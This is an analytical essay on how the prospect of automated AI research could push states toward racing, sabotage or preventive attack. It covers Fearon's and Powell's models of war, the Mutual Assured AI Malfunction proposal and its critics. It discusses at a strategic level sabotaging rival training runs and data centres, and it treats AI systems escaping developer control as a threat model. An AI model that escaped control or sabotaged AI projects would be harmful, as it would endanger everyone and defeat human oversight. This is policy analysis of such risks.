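# Racing, sabotage and preventive attack between states nearing automated AI research

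## Why automated AI research could set states against one another

Automated AI research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out with little or no human work. At the leading AI companies today, models write much of the code but people still direct the research. If AI systems also took over directing the research, each generation of AI could design the next, and AI might start to improve much faster. The country where this happened first, most likely the United States or China, might then quickly pull far ahead of every other country.

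The danger of conflict begins when governments foresee, or at least suspect, that automated AI research could put one state permanently ahead. A state that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to rush its own programme, sabotage its rival's, or attack while it still can. A state that expects to lead has to take these possible responses into account. This argument combines recent and much disputed forecasts about AI with a theory of war that political scientists developed with battleships and missiles in mind.

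### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

The work that AI systems would have to take over falls roughly into two kinds, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists think up hypotheses, make sense of unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. AI has so far helped most with the engineering. Full automation means that AI systems drive the entire process, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by about 2028, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

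The idea of a self-improving machine is decades old. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) prefer the term "intelligence recursion", for a population of AIs designing its successors without human help rather than one program that edits itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, which on paper would equal the labour of a million researchers. They assume that overall progress would speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

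If automation speeds up AI research tenfold, a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Suppose two states have been advancing at the same pace, one six months ahead of the other, and the leader automates its research. Over the next six months, it makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower then automates its own research, gets the same speed-up, and covers those five years of progress in six months. It is still only six months behind, but that lag now represents five years of progress at the old pace, and the gap in capability is what matters in a confrontation. If the speed-up itself keeps growing, because better AIs are also better at making AIs, the gap widens further.

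It is uncertain whether any of this would happen. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, since the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Fist and colleagues point out that full automation might only keep the current trend going, because experiments need computing power, which extra researchers do not supply, and each improvement may take more effort than the last. In that case, a six-month lead would still be worth about six months.

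Even the possibility of an explosive acceleration may be enough to create a risk of conflict. Most of the workshop's participants accepted that one could occur, and that it could happen secretly inside a company, with few outward signs until the results were in use. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that sole possession of powerful AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one state to get its way against all others and to keep that position. But they expect foreign governments to worry about such an advantage, and think that enough worry could tempt a government to attack.

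### Haste, sabotage and preventive attack

Haste, or cutting back on safety work in order to arrive first, requires no hostile act against anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their own AI rather than lag behind a rival. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the systems become more capable.

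A state might sabotage a rival's AI research to slow it down. It could corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or damage the equipment the run depends on. Much of this could be covert, so the victim might not know whom to blame or might mistake the damage for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues base a system of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

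Preventive attack is the open use of force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Data centres are the obvious targets, but an attack could also hit other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the early nuclear age, neither of which led to an attack. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

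These pressures can reinforce one another. A state that fears sabotage has reason to finish sooner and to hide its work. Its rival then sees less of that work, may assume the worst, and has less time to act if it intends to.

Writers on AI often call a preventive attack "preemptive". A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. In a preventive attack, no strike is imminent, but the attacker worries about how strong its rival will be in the coming years. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence, but the danger it describes is mostly preventive. A state can calm a rival's preemptive fear by standing its forces down, but a preventive fear persists even when no forces have moved, because it concerns research that may look entirely peaceful.

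### The security dilemma

This can happen even if neither state wants conquest. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how states satisfied with the status quo can still end up threatening each other. Many steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain once needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whatever the British intended, so its rivals built ships too.

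In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state's preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. When attack is easier and the preparations look the same, the world is "doubly dangerous" because peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and, in a crisis, have the same incentive to strike first. Jervis found no case that fits completely, but he thought Europe before 1914 came close because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had a great advantage.

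Advanced AI meant for defence is hard to tell from AI meant for attack. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often work in the same way. A cluster of chips that a company used to automate its research for profit would look from outside much like one that a government used to seek dominance. It is harder to say whether AI favours attack over defence, and the answer probably differs between fields such as computer security and biology.

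Jervis also stressed how much harm a state would suffer if it misjudged a rival. A state that one surprise might ruin has to react to ambiguous signs, whereas one that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. His example was the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions, because they were divided over how much harm coming second would do. Much of the present argument about AI is over the same question, and that harm looks as great as it can be to anyone who believes that no rival could ever catch up with the first state to automate research.

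### The commitment problem

The security dilemma explains suspicion and arms races better than it explains war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be some settlement they would both prefer. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can spend $20 to go to war with an even chance of winning it all. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. A theory of war has to explain why they do not agree on one.

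Fearon found two good explanations for why states go to war when both would prefer a deal. The first is that states keep secrets about their strength and resolve and have reasons to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one state will have an incentive to break the deal and no world government will stop it.

Preventive war belongs under the second explanation. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it offers a declining state generous terms. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way, because by then fighting would go worse for it. Both sides know this from the start. The rising state can concede at most everything in dispute today, and it cannot commit to keeping those terms, because it will later be strong enough to take back what it gave. If today's concessions do not make up for the expected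 losses, the declining state does better to fight at once. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, and it may not expect the stronger rival to attack at all.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition in a compact form. Let *D* be the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

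*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. No rise is large enough if war would destroy half or more, because *D* cannot exceed 1. The model therefore gives a reason for war but also a limit on it, and this limit is important for states with nuclear weapons.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell shows that bargaining fails when power shifts more between rounds than the states save by not fighting. If the shift is slow, the states can adjust, with the rising state giving a little and gaining a little before the two bargain again. If automated AI research compressed ten years of change into one, the states would have a tenth of the time to renegotiate, and power would shift correspondingly more between rounds.

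Powell traces preemptive war to the same mechanism. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates instead of attacking shifts power towards its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first.

### Why a promise may not help

Suppose an American president sincerely promised never to use advanced AI against the survival of the Chinese state. Sincerity makes no difference in Fearon's model. The declining state attacks even though each side understands the other's motives perfectly, because the future balance of power will decide what the rising state demands. Better information would not necessarily prevent war either. Powell observes that Britain moved closer to war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

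Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI would make such a promise harder to believe. First, a penalty that would deter a government today, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, might look trivial beside what it could gain once it was dominant. Second, governments change, and the people in them may change too when they find an overwhelming advantage within reach. Jervis had made a similar point long before, that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors.

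The summer of 1914 illustrates the difficulty. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon says the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Austria would have given way to a stronger Russia, which would then have pushed further. Fearon does not claim that this logic caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, and fear of its growing power made them more willing to risk war. In general, preventive motives probably do no more than increase leaders' willingness to take such risks.

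In principle, states could avoid this problem by adjusting the balance of power itself, rather than only promising how they will use their power. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, and that European powers once allowed each other compensating gains of territory for this purpose. With AI, this might mean sharing chips or models, or stopping short of automating research. In a related model, Powell finds that concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance only slightly, but can do so if one shifts it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Automated research could also shift the balance sharply, in which case there may be no small concession to make.

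### A condition for attack

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. It is an illustration and not an estimate. To a government that is weighing an attack on a rival's AI programme, attack looks worthwhile when

*q* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the rival's success would bring it dominance, *L* is the loss that this dominance would cause, *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* is the expected loss from attacking, including losses from escalation. Losses are measured on a scale where 100 is the attacker's destruction in a nuclear war. With *q* = 0.5, *L* = 40 and *s* = 0.5, the left side is 10, so attacking is worthwhile only if *C* is below 10. If the operation and ordinary reprisals contribute 3 to *C*, a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war adds another 7, which brings *C* to 10 and makes attacking no longer worthwhile.

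The same calculation suggests why sabotage would tempt a government sooner than open attack. A covert operation might have only a 0.2 chance of stopping the rival, which lowers the left side to 4, but it still looks worthwhile if the government's expected loss from it is 2.

The inequality compares attacking only with doing nothing, although the government could also try to catch up. It assumes an attack would stop the rival permanently or not at all, although most attacks would only delay it. It omits the chance that the rival's AI would escape control and harm everyone, which would be another reason to stop the rival. It also has no term for a settlement, so it applies only where the commitment problem has already ruled one out.

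Most disagreement about what states will or should do concerns these four quantities. Fearon, writing thirty years later in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would make *q* small and keep *C* large. Proposals for reassurance try to lower what a rival expects to lose. Arguments about whether spies could detect the decisive moment, or whether bombs and malware could do lasting damage, are about *s*. Leaders have to guess all four under pressure, and Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a government might attack because it believed its rival was close to a disarming advantage, even if no such advantage was technically possible. In the example above, a government that put *q* at 0.1 would attack only if *C* were below 2, while one that put it at 0.9 would accept a *C* of up to 18.

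## The case for deterrence by mutual sabotage

A government that finds open attack on a rival's AI programme too dangerous may still find sabotage worthwhile. In a paper released in March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to promote stability. They argue that if every government expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Critics replied within days, and Hendrycks answered them that September.

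### Why a rival's success and its failure are both threats

Suppose China learns that the United States is about to automate its AI research fully. The Americans may become strong enough to dictate terms to China if they keep control of the resulting superintelligence, and the AI may threaten everyone if they lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China's survival is at risk in both cases, and that a great power in this position would try to disable the project without waiting to see which one occurred.

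This premise makes reassurance difficult. Better American safety research would make an accident less likely, but it would also make a controlled and dominant American superintelligence more likely. A sincere American promise to behave well would not reduce the risk of an accident. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, adds that even a state's allies would have grounds for alarm if it let AI systems design their own successors, because a loss of control would endanger those allies too.

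The inequality in the previous section left out this second danger. To include it, let *m* be the chance that the rival's AI escapes control and *M* the loss if it does. An attack then looks worthwhile when

(*q* × *L* + *m* × *M*) × *s* > *C*.

With the earlier values (*q* = 0.5, *L* = 40, *s* = 0.5), the left side was 10. A 10 per cent chance of an escape as bad as destruction in a nuclear war (*m* = 0.1, *M* = 100) raises it to 15, so the government would accept a 50 per cent larger expected loss from attacking.

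Hendrycks and colleagues argue for deterrence partly by rejecting the alternatives. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because neither side could check on the other. They also criticise the idea of a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first, which a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024. Such a project would be easy to spot by satellite, and they doubt that China would wait quietly for it to succeed.

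### From espionage to open hostilities

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions against a rival's AI projects. States start with espionage. They can then move to covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing who is responsible, and then to overt cyberattacks. The fourth step is physical attack on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The fifth is wider hostilities, including large-scale attacks on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

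Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the lower steps should be enough to stop a project. The upper steps still strengthen the lower ones, since a government that ignored a cyberattack would have to worry about escalation.

However, MAIM requires the lower steps, such as cyberattack and covert sabotage, to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to these methods, the only threat left would be a missile strike. The situation would then be dangerously unstable, because a government would have to choose between tolerating a rival's project and bombing it. MAIM is therefore safest when AI projects are poorly defended against spies and hackers, but governments would normally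 want their own companies to be well defended.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that are easy to run together. They say that MAIM already describes the position of the great powers, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. They also say that governments should maintain this state of affairs. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, pulls the two apart. Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the reasoning would be the same with the roles swapped. He reduces the argument to three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

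1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore take action against American AI development.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three are true, Chinese threats or attacks will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. Delaney calls this conclusion descriptive MAIM. Normative MAIM is the further conclusion that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should help bring this about.

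Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent. Chinese intelligence would probably follow American progress closely, but influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He gives the second claim about 60 per cent. Governments will run great risks to protect their sovereignty, and China would not trust the United States to respect it after winning. But China might fear American retaliation, or might expect to copy American advances quickly enough that no large gap opened.

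The third claim also gets a probability of about 60 per cent. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than achieve supremacy over China, and a settlement would be easier to accept if China offered to slow down too. But hawks in Washington might treat any concession as weakness. American officials might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence.

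Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's estimate of about 25 per cent for descriptive MAIM. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent, which he does not state, that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States presses on regardless. The first two claims together have a probability of 42 per cent, and in 40 per cent of those cases the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but on these figures the dangerous failure is about two-thirds as likely as the success.

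Delaney also counts the second claim as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. A threat so convincing that China never had to carry it out would not count. His 25 per cent is therefore closer to an estimate of how likely sabotage is to force the United States to stop than of how likely the fear of sabotage is to make it stop.

That distinction also bears on the claim that MAIM is already the default. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger is real because most of the leading AI companies are planning for AI systems to take over AI research. These plans also show that fear of sabotage is not yet stopping them. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that MAIM needs states to recognise their situation, and that they have not yet done so. In that case, MAIM is the "default" only in the sense that states are able to sabotage one another's projects, and they are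 not yet deterring one another.

Delaney separately considers whether MAIM is desirable by comparing three outcomes. In the first, sabotage escalates into nuclear war. In the second, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, which gives researchers more time to work out how to make AI pursue its developers' intended goals. In the third, China never intervenes and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks the technical problem is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept even some physical attacks to get one, while someone who thinks the problem is manageable and fears nuclear winter more should want to avoid the whole confrontation. People also disagree about whether, and by how much, a future shared with the Chinese government would be worse than one led by the United States.

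Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to the strategists who analysed mutual assured destruction during the Cold War without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison is fair up to a point, but they also advise states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, arguing that better cyberattacks would make physical ones unnecessary.

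### Keeping the standoff stable

Most of the practical advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about keeping limited sabotage from turning into a war. It recommends, for example, that rivals make the ladder of escalation clear to each other in advance, so that a government hit by a cyberattack can recognise it as a limited move against an AI project and not the start of a general war. This works only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge.

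Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states leave their large data centres vulnerable. The idea comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. A country with good enough defences might have felt free to strike first, so each side was safer if both remained exposed. By the same reasoning, a state that buried its data centres or otherwise hardened them against attack would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Even a rumour of such work could cause alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against it.

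This reasoning extends to computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to be secure against well-financed terrorist groups, but do not recommend security that would keep out the most capable states. Delaney draws the same conclusion for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. But the weaknesses that let a rival sabotage a model may also let the rival steal it. Theft could reduce the danger of dominance by keeping the two sides close in capability. It could also give a reckless government a powerful model without that government having to learn how to build one safely.

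The other measures are easier for governments to accept. Building data centres in remote places would keep cities away from any attack on them, just as the superpowers put missile silos far from large populations. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, so that they don't attack ordinary AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility complied with agreed limits, whereas a human inspector might learn secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also want tight control over AI chips, because deterrence would fail against terrorists or a government that did not care about the consequences.

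They sort the tools for maintaining MAIM by what the tools do and by whether states use them alone or together:

| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a rival is doing | Espionage | Verification, including inspections |
| Stopping a dangerous project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

States can already take the steps in the middle column, but those in the right-hand column, which would do most to prevent mistakes, require rivals to cooperate. The standoff would therefore be most dangerous at the start, when governments could sabotage one another but had not yet agreed on how to inspect a data centre or shut one down.

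### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect it to push states toward replacing it. A state that wants the benefits of more capable AI has to persuade its rivals not to sabotage its project, and the obvious way is to let them see what it is doing. Meanwhile, ordinary AI would make countries richer, and leaders with more to lose from conflict might be more willing to make deals with each other. Eventually the powers could begin an intelligence recursion together. Several states would supervise it, and it would proceed slowly, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

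Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as the natural way to reach such an agreement. They argue that wary governments would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage gives them a way to stop violations and gives a reluctant rival a reason to allow inspections.

MAIM partly solves the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise to be restrained once it is dominant, but under MAIM it does not need to, because its rivals prevent the shift in power. The problem would return once a jointly supervised project produced a superintelligence, because the agreement to share its benefits would have to hold from then on. If one state could seize the system, or learn enough from the joint work to build its own in secret, the others would still need to be able to stop it. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether the standoff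 lasts, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds, even if the rival has attacked no one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM does not replace MAD, so the United States and China would be vulnerable to each other's sabotage and missiles at the same time.

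In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that MAIM could be as dependable as MAD, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and the victim might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither point is relevant because MAIM does not rest on retaliation. A government that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason not to start, even if it will never find out who did it. They add that MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for generations, while MAIM would only have to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify.

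In one respect, the MAIM threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one. Carrying out a nuclear threat could destroy the country that made it, whereas a government might sabotage a rival's training run with little harm to itself. States could therefore show their resolve in small ways, which is almost impossible with nuclear weapons.

MAD, though, puts less pressure on countries to act early. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate after being attacked. A country relying on sabotage loses its threat once its rival succeeds. If it is unsure how close the rival is, acting early may be the safer choice for its own survival, and the rival knows this. Nuclear strategists worked to remove this pressure by making sure each side's weapons could survive a first strike. MAIM has no equivalent, because sabotage only works before the rival succeeds.

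### Does sabotage cost the target enough to deter it?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, raised three objections to MAIM. The most damaging is that the threat may be too small to deter. A state that gives in has to halt its bid for superintelligence, and a state that defies MAIM and is sabotaged loses its bid too. If the two losses are about the same, the state might as well try.

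*Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a similar doubt. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, one of which is that the threat must outweigh what the target stands to gain. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to meet this condition.

The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose sabotage would stop a racing state with probability *s*, and that success would be worth *G* to it. Let *k* be whatever sabotage costs that state beyond the loss of a project it would otherwise have given up. The threat deters only if

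*s* × *k* > (1 − *s*) × *G*.

If a state loses nothing by being sabotaged (*k* = 0), sabotage deters it only if it is certain to work. Suppose the prize, *G*, is worth 40 on the scale where destruction in a nuclear war is a loss of 100. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *k* has to be above 4.4 to deter. If it works half the time, *k* has to be above 40, the value of the prize.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. Threats aimed at an especially risky method, such as letting AI systems do all the research, could push a determined state towards safer methods. The state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused inspections and hardened its facilities despite warnings, its rivals would have ample confirmation that it was hostile. They add that they do not believe any state would in practice pursue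 dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

The point about risky methods is the best part of the reply. A state that gave up fully automated research could keep the rest of its AI industry, but if it crossed that line, it might lose the data centres the rest depended on. This makes *k* large in the inequality. A narrow threat may therefore deter better than a broad one, provided both sides understand where the line is.

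The point about confirmation is much weaker. A state bent on dominance would harden its data centres, but so would one that feared sabotage, and MAIM gives every state reason to fear it. This is Jervis's security dilemma again. A government that treated hardening as proof of hostility could attack a rival that only wanted to protect itself.

The objection still applies in full to a demand that a rival give up advanced AI altogether. To deter a state from pursuing something so valuable, sabotage would have to be almost certain to succeed, or the state would have to fear something worse, most likely escalation to war. Although MAIM does not formally depend on retaliation, fear of a wider conflict would probably account for much of the deterrence, and governments cannot use that fear without running some risk of the conflict itself.

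A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that deterrence cannot restrain a winner-takes-all race, because governments will accept even a high risk of catastrophe when the alternative is certain defeat. This argument is stronger when the deterrent is a shared danger than when it is sabotage. A government that risks everyone's death could still win if the disaster doesn't happen, but it could not expect to win if its rivals could reliably sabotage its projects. The argument therefore again depends on how reliable sabotage would be.

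### Coercion or self-defence?

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to disable it is an attempt to keep some balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect opinion to change, as it did on nuclear deterrence, where ideas that later became ordinary would have sounded absurd in 1930.

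Their answer is reasonable if the rival is bidding for dominance and is close to achieving it. But a government may have to decide without knowing whether either is true. Most leading American AI projects belong to companies that say they are building commercial products. If China sabotaged one of them, American leaders would probably see this as an unprovoked attack on a private business, whatever China called it. Attacking a project that might bring dominance in several years would also be preventive, not preemptive, and the case for self-defence is weaker when no attack is imminent.

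How the victim reacts may matter more than who is morally right. A government that thinks it has suffered aggression is more likely to retaliate, so sabotage is riskier for both sides when they disagree about who the aggressor is. The comparison with Iran helps little here, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Could a mistake start a war?

The third objection from Rehman and colleagues is that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but they argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, governments would fear one another's projects and have the means to sabotage them. On this view, agreed steps and inspections can only help, because without them governments would have the same fears and no rules for acting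 on them.

Proponents of MAIM are right that the danger predates their proposal. States already spy on and hack one another, and a government that feared for its survival would think of sabotage on its own. Critics would have to show that MAIM makes mistakes more likely than an unmanaged race would.

Three parts of the proposal could each make an early attack easier or more tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare more cyberattacks, leave their own projects exposed and make their readiness to attack well known. The measures that would reduce mistakes, above all inspections, need a rival's consent and would take time to arrange. A government could take the first three steps without ever securing these measures, which would make matters worse. The proposal also assumes that states can observe one another's progress well enough, which Jason Ross Arnold disputes in *Superintelligence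 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Covert sabotage may not work as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival knows that it was attacked, and roughly by whom. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues value covert attacks partly because the victim may mistake them for ordinary technical trouble, in which case they may delay a project but can't warn anyone. Overt attacks can serve as warnings, but they are more likely to provoke a response.

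Fearon traced some wars to what states hide from each other, but covert sabotage could also leave a state mistaken about its own strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it. Two states could then go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning.

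### Threatening rivals while protecting oneself

Some American policy proposals from 2026 consider disabling a rival's AI project. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that American policymakers run a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), a report in the magazine Futurism, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline goes further than Stokes's recommendation, which is to find out in advance what an intervention would involve. Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, so his case for intervening is less absolute than that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

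Other proposals aim to protect American AI from attack. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI systems by threatening responses such as economic sanctions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient, so that conflict becomes less attractive and American progress continues. Karl Mueller co-wrote the RAND critique with Michael Mazarr, who also favours resilience, alongside mutual restraint and assurance, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

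A country that followed both sets of advice would be ready to sabotage its rivals while protecting itself from sabotage. This would be attractive to a country that did it alone, but if two rivals did it, each would see the other gaining the means both to attack and to defend itself, which is the situation the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tried to prevent. MAIM depends on both sides accepting that they are vulnerable, which is the part governments are least likely to want.

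The leading state would find deterrence by mutual sabotage hardest to accept. It would have to leave its best projects open to attack and give up a lead it might otherwise extend, whereas a state with little hope of winning would give up almost nothing. Delaney notes that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to use sabotage. American officials who believe their country is ahead would probably agree to a standoff only if they were convinced that a rival could stop them.

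## The case for staying ahead

Many American officials and AI executives would rather keep their country's lead than accept a standoff. They expect someone to build powerful AI whatever the United States does, and they think the first country to control it may be able to dictate terms to the rest. If so, they want that country to be a democracy. But they disagree about how to use a lead. Some want to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, while others want to be far enough ahead of China that they can slow down without losing the lead.

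### What a lead would be good for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 forecast of the next decade in AI. He compared the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons, and wrote that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote the passage in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of racing. Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed the crash programme that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first.

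The case for staying ahead rests on four assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out in *Against racing to AGI*. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that a country that controls AGI while its rivals do not would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that a country's security depends on who has that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

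For anyone who accepts all four, a lead is attractive because, unlike a treaty, it does not depend on a rival's promises. A dominant China could not credibly commit to restraint, for the reasons Fearon gave, and the United States would not have to rely on such a commitment if it stayed ahead.

A lead also gives a company time to test its models. A company that is a year ahead can spend months testing a new model thoroughly and still be first, but a company that is only a month ahead would come second if it did the same. The extra time would be most valuable during the shift to automated research, when the systems would be changing fastest.

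Being ahead could also help the United States in negotiations. China has more reason to accept limits on a race it expects to lose, and the United States would have chips and technology to offer in return. But a state that is clearly winning may lose interest in a deal.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits to their pace, and that governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian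 states. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

One of the better arguments for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss, is that safety researchers need capable systems to study, so slower progress in AI might mean slower progress in safety. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. If Amodei is right, today's models already give researchers plenty to study, but researchers lack the time to study them.

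Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, examines a limit of Amodei's plan in *The Race to What?* Democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, Amodei fears, those projects could pull ahead and might then lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily.

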